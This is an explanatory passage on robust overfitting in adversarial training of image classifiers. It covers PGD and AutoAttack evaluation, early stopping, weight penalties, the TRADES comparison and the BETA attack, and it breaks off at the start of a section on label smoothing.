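# Remedies for robust overfitting in adversarial training: early stopping, label smoothing, data augmentation and synthetic data

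## Adversarial training and the decline of robust accuracy

Adversarial training trains neural networks, mostly image classifiers, to give the same output when an attacker makes small changes to the input. During training, an attack algorithm perturbs each image within a fixed limit to raise the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its prediction is), and the network learns from the perturbed image instead of the original. The method took shape in the mid-2010s and is still among the most reliable defences. It has a weakness that ordinary training mostly lacks, called robust overfitting. Past a certain point, further training makes the network less robust on images it has not seen. The general remedies are to stop training early, soften the labels, augment the images or add synthetic ones, and they differ a good deal in how much robustness they recover.

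### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that they could arbitrarily change a network's prediction by altering a test image too slightly for a person to notice. Networks with other architectures, and even networks trained on different images, also tended to misclassify the same altered images.

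Whether a network resists such images depends on what the attacker may do. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the threat model as the set of all valid images within a distance ε of the original. If the network classifies the original correctly, any image in that set that it misclassifies is an adversarial example. The most common distance is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files store these values on a scale from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each red, green and blue value by at most 8. The main alternative, ℓ2, measures the Euclidean length of the whole change.

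Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the threat model into the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct class, δ a perturbation, S the set of perturbations that the threat model allows, and L the loss. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation in S that gives this network the highest loss on this image, and in the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep even that loss low. If the loss were small for every δ in S, no permitted attack could succeed, including attacks not yet invented. But nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network of useful size, so in practice the result is only as good as the attack used to approximate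 the maximum.

### One step of projected gradient descent

The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. It starts from a random perturbation inside the limit and repeats

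$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\!\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(t)},\, y)\right)$$

where α is the step size and the clipping, the "projection" in the name, brings any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a blue value of 120 starts at 127 if the random start adds 7. If the gradient there is positive, the first step raises the perturbation to +9, which exceeds the limit, so clipping cuts it to +8 and the value becomes 128. If the gradient is negative at the next step, the perturbation falls to +6. All 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image move at once in this way, each according to the sign of its own gradient, regardless of the gradient's size. Ten steps can cover 20 units, more than the 16-unit width of the permitted range, so a value can reach either end of the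 range from any random start.

Each update of adversarial training runs this attack on a batch of images, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, and changes the weights once. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations per update, which makes the method slow. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies taking the gradient at the worst-case point. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

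They also tested whether PGD finds perturbations close to the worst case by running it from 100,000 random starts on several individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They acknowledged that a rare and much worse perturbation could still exist.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

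Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. With ordinary training, the network reached 95.2% clean accuracy. After adversarial training with seven-step PGD at a perturbation limit of 8/255, clean accuracy was 87.3%, and robust accuracy at the same limit was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Because the result depends on the attack, any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

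PGD greatly overestimates the robust accuracy of some defences. Croce and Hein traced this to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss that it usually maximises. When a network assigns the correct class a probability close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant has this effect without changing its predictions, so a network can appear robust only because of the scale of its outputs.

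Their replacement for the first problem, Auto-PGD, begins with large steps and halves the step size when the loss stops rising reliably. For the second they proposed a loss that does not depend on scale, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - s_y}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

The numerator compares the highest score among the wrong classes, $m$, with the score of the correct class, $s_y$. The denominator is the distance between the highest and third-highest scores overall, so any constant factor multiplying all the scores cancels.

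AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings: Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss; Auto-PGD on a version of the DLR loss that targets particular wrong classes; FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision; and Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients. An image counts towards a network's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 networks from published defences and, for all but one, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The gap exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. The network of Mądry and colleagues dropped only three points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, which supports their conjecture about PGD, at least for networks trained with PGD.

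AutoAttack is still the accepted test of robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to evaluate every entry. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its robust models from RobustBench and counts 98 CIFAR-10 models there at the perturbation limit of 8/255.

### A training run that gets worse

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust accuracy on the test set throughout training. They used a 28-layer Wide ResNet, a residual network with extra channels in each layer, at ten times the basic width. They trained it with ten-step PGD at 8/255. They set the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) to 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150, where an epoch is one pass through the training set.

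Nothing looks unusual up to epoch 100. Shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, robust accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD jumps to 56.8%. It only declines from there, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Robust overfitting is this fall on test images during a continued rise on training images. The best checkpoint is the saved model with the highest robust test accuracy in the run, and the final checkpoint is the model at the end. The overfitting gap is the difference in robust test accuracy between them, which is 8.2 points in this run.

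The decline in robust accuracy does not show up in clean accuracy, which rose slightly from 86.1% at the best checkpoint to 86.6% at the end of training.

These robust accuracies were measured with PGD and would be lower under AutoAttack. For a CIFAR-10 network released by Rice and colleagues with a reported robust accuracy of 58%, Croce and Hein measured 53.42% with AutoAttack at 8/255. Most of the difference comes from the change of loss, since Auto-PGD lowered the accuracy only to 57.00% with the cross-entropy loss but to 53.43% with the targeted DLR loss alone. Training methods can be compared reliably only under the same attack.

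Rice and colleagues suspected the learning rate because robust accuracy began to fall soon after the rate's first drop. They tried several smoother schedules, including linear and cosine declines. The accuracy curves became smoother but still turned downwards, and each peaked lower than with the stepwise schedule. They found the same pattern on three other image datasets. Later work has confirmed the pattern and found that it depends on the size of the permitted perturbation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 runs at limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 and finds the decline much less pronounced at 2/255. This fits the behaviour of ordinary training, which is equivalent to adversarial training with a limit of zero.

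### Why ordinary training and double descent do not explain it

In ordinary training, practitioners commonly use networks with far more parameters than they seem to need and train them for as long as they can. The network often fits every training image, and its performance on new images rarely suffers. Practitioners save the best checkpoint in ordinary training too, but Rice and colleagues remark that it tends to come from the end of the run.

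*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) shows that when 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels are deliberately wrong, test error falls, rises and falls again over 4,000 epochs, provided the network is wide enough to fit the data. This is double descent over training time. In the better-known version, test error follows the same pattern as networks grow, rising around the point where the network can just fit the training set. Double descent is a standard explanation of why very large networks do not overfit badly, and it makes the result of Rice and colleagues puzzling. If longer training and a larger network both add capacity to fit the data, both should eventually help.

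To separate the effects of longer training and greater width, they trained Wide ResNets of many widths in the same way. Longer training lowered robust test accuracy at every width, while greater width raised it for both the best and final checkpoints. The final checkpoints' robust accuracy did trace a double-descent curve, with the turn at a width factor of 5, well before the networks could fit the perturbed training images completely. At a width factor of 20, the best checkpoint reached 58.2% and the final one 51.2%, compared with 56.8% and 48.6% in the run above, which used half that width.

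So double descent and robust overfitting occur together in the same networks, and double descent cannot explain robust overfitting. Making the network larger also does little to prevent the decline, since the final checkpoint of the double-width network is still more than five points below the best checkpoint of the ordinary one. These runs lasted about 200 epochs, far fewer than the 4,000 in the experiment with wrong labels, so they cannot rule out a much later recovery. The curves show no sign of one, though, and testing for it would take a great deal of computation because PGD runs at every step.

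### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from robust overfitting, despite the similar name. It can occur in training with single-step attacks such as FGSM, which many researchers have tried because PGD is slow. Wong, Rice and Kolter, who named the failure in *Fast is better than free* (2020), showed that single-step training can work but sometimes fails abruptly, with robust accuracy under PGD dropping to 0% even on the training images. *SORA* (2026) describes the collapse as taking only a few epochs, during which robustness to FGSM rises quickly. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) reports that clean accuracy stays high throughout, and still treats the problem as a central obstacle for fast adversarial training.

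In effect, the network has learned to resist one weak attack. FGSM assumes that the loss is roughly linear within the permitted range. A network can satisfy the training objective by distorting the loss so that a single large step fails to find an adversarial example, even though a series of small steps still finds one. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers evidence of this distortion by showing that, before the collapse, a few training perturbations lower the loss when they should raise it.

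Starting FGSM from a random perturbation helps only to a limited extent. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), argue that the random start works because it makes the average perturbation smaller, and FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate for smaller perturbations. When they doubled the usual perturbation limit to 16/255, training with randomised FGSM gave 22.24% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, compared with 30.65% for training with ten-step PGD.

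Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting is a gradual decline in robustness to the same attack used in training, and it appears only on test images. It therefore cannot be detected from the training set, whereas running PGD on a few training images immediately reveals catastrophic overfitting. The two can also occur separately. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, reducing the step size to 7/255 prevented catastrophic overfitting, but robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% at the best checkpoint to 40.2% at the end of training. A stronger training attack eliminates catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting.

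### Proposed causes

Robust overfitting has no agreed explanation. One proposed cause is a shortage of data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises theoretical results in which robust learning needs significantly more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even for simple data. Another is that the labels may be wrong or too confident for images that an attack has perturbed. A third is that training settles in sharp minima, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* proposes an explanation based on the features that several classes share.

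In the most recent proposal, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) argue that each architecture has a stable set of training images it cannot learn robustly, and that it eventually memorises noise in these images, which spoils the robust features it has learned from the rest. To find the set, they trained 60 models per architecture, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and kept the images that all 60 misclassified at their most robust epoch. ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, had 5,217 such images, about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set. A Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10 had 1,697.

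This is a plausible reason why larger networks are more robust. It may not predict how far robust accuracy will fall, because the wide network has few unlearnable images, yet an architecture of the same depth and width lost 8.2 points in the run described above. The two observations are compatible, since Lee and Chung's theory allows a very small share of such images to cause the drop, but the number of unlearnable images is then a poor predictor of the drop's size.

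### Two ways for a remedy to help

A remedy can close the overfitting gap, so that the final checkpoint is nearly as robust as the best one, or it can make the best checkpoint more robust. Papers do not always distinguish these effects, although whether a remedy is worth using depends on which it has.

Suppose a new method raises the final checkpoint of the CIFAR-10 run from 48.6% to 56.8% but leaves the best checkpoint unchanged. Robust accuracy at the end of training rises by 8.2 points, but someone who already kept the best checkpoint gains no robust accuracy, though the exact choice of checkpoint may matter less. Doubling the network's width narrowed the gap between the two checkpoints only from 8.2 to 7.0 points, but it added 1.4 points to the best checkpoint, so it improves robust accuracy whichever of the two is kept.

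A small gap can also mislead, because the gap shrinks whenever the best checkpoint gets worse. Rice and colleagues found that heavy penalties on the size of the weights brought the training and test curves together and eliminated the overfitting. But the penalties constrained the network so much that its final robust accuracy was lower than with a milder penalty. To judge whether a small gap is an improvement, readers also need the best checkpoint's robust accuracy, measured with the same attack.

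## Early stopping

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which compares checkpoints on images the network has not trained on and keeps the one with the highest robust accuracy. The technique is much older than adversarial training, where it is now the default. Any other remedy is worth using only if it improves on the results of early stopping alone.

### Choosing a checkpoint

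The trainer sets aside some of the labelled training images as a validation set. After each epoch, an attack such as ten-step PGD perturbs these images within the limit used in training, and the trainer records the share that the network still classifies correctly. The trainer saves the weights whenever that share reaches a new high, and uses the last saved weights as the final model.

Early stopping can mean halting the run once validation accuracy has declined for a while, which saves computation, or finishing the schedule and picking a checkpoint afterwards. A rule that halts training at the first plateau could miss a later improvement, such as the jump in robust accuracy just after epoch 100 in the CIFAR-10 run described above. Attacking 1,000 validation images adds only about 2% to the computation of each epoch when the training set has 49,000 images.

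The trainer has to compare checkpoints by robust accuracy, because clean accuracy does not reveal the decline in robustness. Lee and Chung followed individual test images from the most robust checkpoint of a run to the last one. Some images lost their robustness, but the network still classified them correctly without perturbation. Overfitting had distorted the decision boundary near these images but left them on the correct side of it.

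For a network that has to resist several threat models at once, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) recommends choosing the checkpoint by union robust accuracy, which counts an image only if the network withstands the attacks under every threat model.

### What 1,000 held-out images can detect

Rice and colleagues chose most of their best checkpoints by accuracy on the test set. This shows how far robust accuracy falls, but it leaks test-set information into the choice of model. They therefore also held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 (a variant of the 18-layer residual network) at 8/255, and picked the checkpoint that was most robust on the held-out images. Its robust accuracy on the test set under ten-step PGD was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint chosen on the test set.

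This is a better result than the size of the validation set might suggest. If a network's true robust accuracy is $p$, the standard error of a measurement on $n$ randomly drawn images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.531 \times 0.469}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value, so 1,000 images could easily give this network anything from 50% to 56%.

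Comparisons between checkpoints are somewhat more precise, because both are evaluated on the same images and only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If two checkpoints disagree on a tenth of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about one point. A set of this size is therefore enough to detect a decline of seven or eight points very clearly and a decline of two points fairly reliably. It is too small to rank neighbouring epochs that are half a point apart, but choosing the slightly worse one barely lowers robust accuracy, which is probably why the validation set did so well.

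A test on 1,000 images is too small to reliably establish a half-point gain of one training method over another. Even the full CIFAR-10 test set has a standard error of 0.5 points for a single network at this accuracy, and accuracy also varies between training runs of the same method. The chosen checkpoint's validation accuracy slightly overestimates its true accuracy because it is the highest of many noisy measurements, so the trainer should report accuracy on separate test images.

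### The learning rate and the position of the peak

In the CIFAR-10 run, robust test accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, from 0.1 to 0.01. A plausible explanation is that large steps keep the weights moving too much to fit the details of individual images. Smaller steps let the weights settle, which at first improves the network on both training and test images. But they also let it fit peculiarities of the training images and their perturbations, and this soon outweighs the improvement. Rice and colleagues observed the link with the learning rate but did not prove a mechanism.

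Their runs on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, suggest that a low learning rate leads to robust overfitting, rather than the cut itself. These runs started at a rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reach only after the first cut, and robust accuracy began to fall before any cut. In the ℓ2 version, it was falling after the ninth epoch.

The size of the learning rate cut affects peak robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a pre-activation ResNet-18 and ten-step PGD at 8/255, the best checkpoint reached 53.3% with the standard cut from 0.1 to 0.01, 50.7% with a cut to 0.05, and 54.0% with a cut to 0.006. Starting at 0.5 instead of 0.1 lowered the peak to 49.0%. Making the standard cut earlier, at epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90, lowered the peak by at most 0.7 points. Rice and colleagues chose these checkpoints using the test set after trying a dozen settings, so the best setting's 0.7-point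 gain may be partly luck. Robust accuracy declined after the peak in every case.

Smoother learning rate schedules lower the peak because they spread out the sudden gain, and overfitting begins before the gain is complete. The most gradual schedule that Rice and colleagues tried reduced the learning rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs over 500 epochs, and it did no better than the shorter ones.

With a cyclic schedule, by contrast, the best checkpoint comes near the end of the run. The learning rate rises from zero to 0.2 over the first two-fifths of training and then falls back to zero. The apparent protection against robust overfitting depends on the length of the schedule. When Rice and colleagues extended the cycle from 200 epochs to 300, both the best and the final checkpoint became less robust.

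They also used a cyclic learning-rate schedule for training with single-step FGSM. After 50 epochs, the final network had a robust accuracy of 46.8% under PGD, about the same as the 46.3% of the best checkpoint from a 200-epoch run with stepwise learning-rate cuts. The network was undertrained with fewer epochs and overfitted with more. A well-chosen short schedule is therefore a form of early stopping. Finding the right length still requires held-out images and a full run for each length tried, whereas choosing among checkpoints takes only one run.

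Muon is an optimiser that orthogonalises weight updates. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, a pre-activation ResNet-18 trained with Muon on CIFAR-10 reached about 40–44% union robust accuracy within 10 to 15 epochs, compared with 25–35% for stochastic gradient descent. Robust accuracy still fell late in training in several runs, and the paper recommends early stopping based on robust validation accuracy as the practical remedy.

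### Best and final accuracy on four datasets

Rice and colleagues measured the overfitting gap on four datasets under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The accuracies below are percentages under PGD, and the final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Gap |
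|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, limit uncertain | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 |

The CIFAR-10 row for ℓ∞ comes from the 28-layer Wide ResNet, the ImageNet rows come from 50-layer ResNets, and the other rows come from pre-activation ResNet-18s. The attack took ten steps on the three smaller datasets. On ImageNet, it took five steps for ℓ∞ and seven for ℓ2.

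On the three smaller datasets, early stopping recovers between one and eight points of robust accuracy. It recovers more under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2, though the CIFAR-10 rows also differ in architecture. A gap of the same size can matter more on a harder dataset. On CIFAR-100, the ℓ∞ network loses 6.7 points from a peak of 28.1%, nearly a quarter of its robust accuracy, while the CIFAR-10 network loses about a seventh.

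The ImageNet gaps are much less informative than they look because Rice and colleagues took two robust networks that other researchers had released and kept training them. The ℓ∞ network's robust accuracy started at 33.6%, rose to 37.3% and eventually fell to an average of 14.5%. The released network was only 3.7 points below the best checkpoint, so the 22.8-point gap between the best and final checkpoints measures the damage from training far beyond the point where the original developers stopped.

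The ImageNet curves were also very noisy. Over the last five epochs, the robust accuracy of the ℓ∞ network had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, compared with 0.4 for the CIFAR-10 network. Noise this large widens the gap between the best epoch and the average of the last five, even without overfitting. Clean accuracy also fell by 13.5 points, which did not happen on CIFAR-10, so general instability may explain part of the decline in robust accuracy.

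Even the perturbation limit is unclear for the ℓ2 network. The published table gives 76/255, the main text gives 128/255, and an appendix to the preprint gives 3. The most likely value is 3, because the appendix also gives a step size of 0.5, which would reach either smaller limit in about one step. The row shows that continued training can ruin this network's robustness, but it is unsuitable for comparisons across threat models.

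### The comparison with TRADES

The overfitting gap also distorted comparisons between training methods. By 2020, researchers had proposed many improvements on training with PGD, and one of the most successful was TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its loss has two parts:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(f(x),\, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The cross-entropy, CE, rewards the correct answer on the unperturbed image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far a perturbation shifts the network's predicted probabilities, whether or not the prediction was correct. A larger β favours stability over clean accuracy.

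TRADES reached a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network had reached 45.8% under an attack with the same perturbation limit and number of steps, so the new loss appeared to add more than ten percentage points.

When Rice and colleagues ran the released TRADES code for a full 200-epoch schedule, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and then fell to 49.4%. TRADES overfits too, and its published result depended on stopping before the decline. The original paper described 100 epochs with learning rate cuts at epochs 75 and 90, but the released code stopped after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first cut. In their reproduction of the 100-epoch schedule, the most robust checkpoint came just after the first cut.

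They then applied early stopping to ordinary PGD training as well. Its best checkpoint reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the figure reported for TRADES, with what they describe as the same architecture and 20-step attack. Under their own, somewhat stronger attack, PGD training reached 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%.

Differences in when training stopped could therefore explain nearly all of the apparent improvement. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's final checkpoint can show a gain as large as the overfitting gap even if the methods are equally good. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping matches virtually all the recent algorithmic gains over PGD training. They directly compared only TRADES, so the evidence for the other methods comes from published figures.

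In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and chose each method's best checkpoint on a held-out set. Under ten-step PGD, robust accuracy was 46.7% for ordinary PGD training, 47.9% for TRADES and 49.1% for MART, a method that emphasises misclassified images. Under the stronger Auto-PGD attack, the figures were 44.4%, 43.3% and 45.0%. The differences are small, and TRADES did better than PGD training under the first attack but worse under the second. TRADES may still be preferable for its adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy, but these results do not show that it is much more robust.

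### Penalties on the weights

A traditional alternative to early stopping is to penalise large weights. An ℓ1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values, multiplied by a constant λ, to the loss and tends to push many weights to zero. An ℓ2 penalty, also known as weight decay, uses the sum of their squares instead. Most training recipes already include a little weight decay. Rice and colleagues tested a range of penalty strengths on the pre-activation ResNet-18.

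Early stopping with the validation set gave a robust accuracy of 53.1% under ten-step PGD at 8/255. At the end of training, the best ℓ1 regularization setting gave 47.0% and the best ℓ2 setting gave 44.8%. An appendix to the preprint lists 48.6% for ℓ2, but the 8.8-point gap printed beside it fits only 44.8%. Both ℓ2 figures are well below the early stopping result, and Cutout and MixUp, which alter the training images, also finished below it.

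Adding early stopping to the penalties changed little. The best checkpoint reached 51.4% with the ℓ1 penalty and 53.6% with the ℓ2 penalty. The ℓ2 figure is 0.3 points higher than the baseline's best checkpoint, a difference too small to mean much on 10,000 test images.

The heavy penalties that eliminate the overfitting probably reduce robust accuracy so much because, unlike early stopping, they also affect the earlier epochs, when the network is still learning features that help on new images.

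### The peak as a ceiling

Early stopping selects a checkpoint from a training run, so it can recover at most the robust accuracy lost to overfitting. The best checkpoint of the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 still misclassifies 43% of the attacked test images, and reducing that error requires a change in the data, the architecture or the training method.

Early stopping therefore helps little when the gap is small, as in the runs at 2/255 described earlier. There was also little to gain from it in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), because the best checkpoint came at the end of training once the training set included 20 million generated images.

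Early stopping also does not explain why the network overfits. If the cause is wrong labels or a badly chosen training objective, correcting it might make early stopping unnecessary and also raise peak robust accuracy. A theoretical result bears on the labels, and an experiment on the objective.

### Overfitting on noiseless data

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, proved that robust overfitting can occur without noise, the cause of overfitting in classical statistics. Their simplest case is linear regression. Each input $x$ has $d$ independent, normally distributed features, and the correct answer is exactly $\langle\theta^\star, x\rangle$ for a fixed vector $\theta^\star$ of length 1. There are fewer training examples than features, so many vectors fit the examples perfectly.

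Ridge regression finds the vector $\hat\theta$ that minimises the average squared error plus $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$. As λ approaches zero, $\hat\theta$ approaches the shortest vector that fits every example. Gradient descent without a penalty converges to the same vector, and a positive λ corresponds to stopping it before it converges. If some positive λ gives a more robust model than λ → 0, then stopping early also gives a more robust model than training to convergence.

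The attacker may add a perturbation δ of length at most ε, provided that it is perpendicular to $\theta^\star$ and so leaves the correct answer unchanged. The model's error on the perturbed input is then

$$\langle \hat\theta - \theta^\star,\, x\rangle + \langle \hat\theta,\, \delta\rangle$$

Let $a$ be the error of $\hat\theta$ in the direction of $\theta^\star$, and let $b$ be the length of the part of $\hat\theta$ that is perpendicular to it. The attacker can exploit only the perpendicular part. By pointing δ along it, with the appropriate sign, the attacker increases the size of the error by $\epsilon b$. Squaring the result and averaging over inputs gives the robust risk:

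$$R_\epsilon = a^2 + (1+\epsilon^2)\,b^2 + \sqrt{\tfrac{8\epsilon^2}{\pi}\, b^2\,(a^2+b^2)}$$

Without an attack, ε is zero and the risk is just $a^2 + b^2$.

The perpendicular part exists even without noise in the data. The shortest vector that fits all the examples is the projection of $\theta^\star$ onto the span of the training inputs. With fewer inputs than features, that span usually does not contain $\theta^\star$, so the projection is too short and points slightly in the wrong direction. A positive λ shrinks the estimate further, which increases $a$ and reduces $b$. For a very small λ, the changes in $a^2$ and $b^2$ almost cancel, so ordinary risk hardly changes, but robust risk falls because it gives $b$ more weight.

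With twice as many features as examples and ε = 0.4, the formula of Donhauser and colleagues gives $a^2 = b^2 = 0.25$ for the model that fits the data perfectly. Its ordinary risk is 0.50 and its robust risk is 0.77. At λ = 0.2, $a^2$ rises to 0.33 and $b^2$ falls to 0.19. Ordinary risk rises slightly, to 0.52, while robust risk falls to 0.75. The improvement is small here but systematic. The best λ increases with the ratio of features to examples. These values are exact only in the limit of many features and examples, though simulations with 1,000 examples matched them closely.

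The regression model trains on unperturbed data, because ordinary adversarial training would prevent a linear regression from fitting the examples perfectly. A linear classifier can still fit perturbed examples perfectly, since it only has to put each one on the correct side of the boundary. Donhauser and colleagues therefore also analysed logistic regression with adversarial training and ℓ∞ perturbations, again with noiseless labels, and found that a positive penalty gives a lower robust risk than a perfect fit. In simulations with eight times as many features as examples, stopping gradient descent early had a similar effect. Early stopping also helped small neural networks trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 3 on a cleaned set of images.

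So early stopping might still help even if the labels were perfect. A linear model cannot show how much of the decline on CIFAR-10 comes from noise. The proofs also concern particular ways of fitting the data, with the shortest vector in regression and the largest margin in classification. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that existing results of this kind do not rule out a different perfectly fitting model with better robustness, and it studies the general question of whether such a model can be provably robust.

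### A different objective for the attacker

Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the training objective. The trainer wants to minimise the share of misclassified images, but this has no useful gradient, so adversarial training uses the cross-entropy loss instead. Suitably scaled, the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error. The trainer can limit the error by lowering this bound, but the attacker can raise it without causing a misclassification.

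An attack that maximises cross-entropy can pick a perturbation that leaves the prediction correct over one that makes it wrong. Suppose a classifier has ten classes. One perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, but the cross-entropy is 2.2. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The prediction is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.7.

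Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one:

$$M_j = f(x+\delta)_j - f(x+\delta)_y$$

where $f$ gives the network's output scores, $y$ is the correct class and $j$ a wrong one. The margin is positive exactly when class $j$ outscores the correct class. Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), searches for a separate perturbation for each wrong class and keeps the one with the largest margin. The trainer then minimises the ordinary cross-entropy on that perturbed image. Since the trainer and the attacker no longer optimise the same quantity in opposite directions, the game between them is not zero-sum.

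They tested the method with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, under ten-step PGD and under Auto-PGD.

| Training attack | PGD, best | PGD, final | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.74 | 39.90 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.67 | 45.39 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.96 | 48.67 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

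Under PGD, ten-step BETA reduces the gap from 6.8 points to 0.3, but its best checkpoint is no more robust than that of PGD training, so it adds nothing to early stopping. The 20-step version raises peak robustness by 3.2 points under PGD and 0.9 under Auto-PGD. However, it runs 20 steps for each of CIFAR-10's nine wrong classes, so it needs about 180 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for ten-step PGD. Part of the gain could also come from the longer attack, since the comparison lacks a 20-step PGD baseline.

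One entry in the table also looks wrong. The final checkpoint of PGD training scores 42.62% under Auto-PGD and 39.90% under ten-step PGD, although Auto-PGD is the stronger attack and should give the lower score. Under Auto-PGD, the overfitting gap of PGD training is only 1.7 points, which leaves much less overfitting for BETA to reduce.

Robey and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting is an artefact of the attacker's unsuitable loss. Donhauser and colleagues observed robust overfitting in logistic regression, which is a counterexample to the general claim. With only two classes, the loss rises whenever the margin of the wrong class rises, so the same perturbation maximises both. The ordinary attack and BETA therefore have the same objective, yet robust overfitting still occurs. An unsuitable loss may still make robust overfitting worse in networks with many classes, which is all that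 the CIFAR-10 experiment could show.

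## Label smoothing and other softened labels

Softened labels change the targets the network is trained to fit, whereas early stopping ends training before fitting the training images does much harm. Adversarial training normally uses one-hot labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A softened label moves some of that probability to the wrong classes. Label smoothing does this by a fixed formula, while distillation takes the probabilities from a trained network.

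### A finite target for the scores

For $K$ classes and a smoothing strength α, the smoothed label is

$$\tilde{y} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

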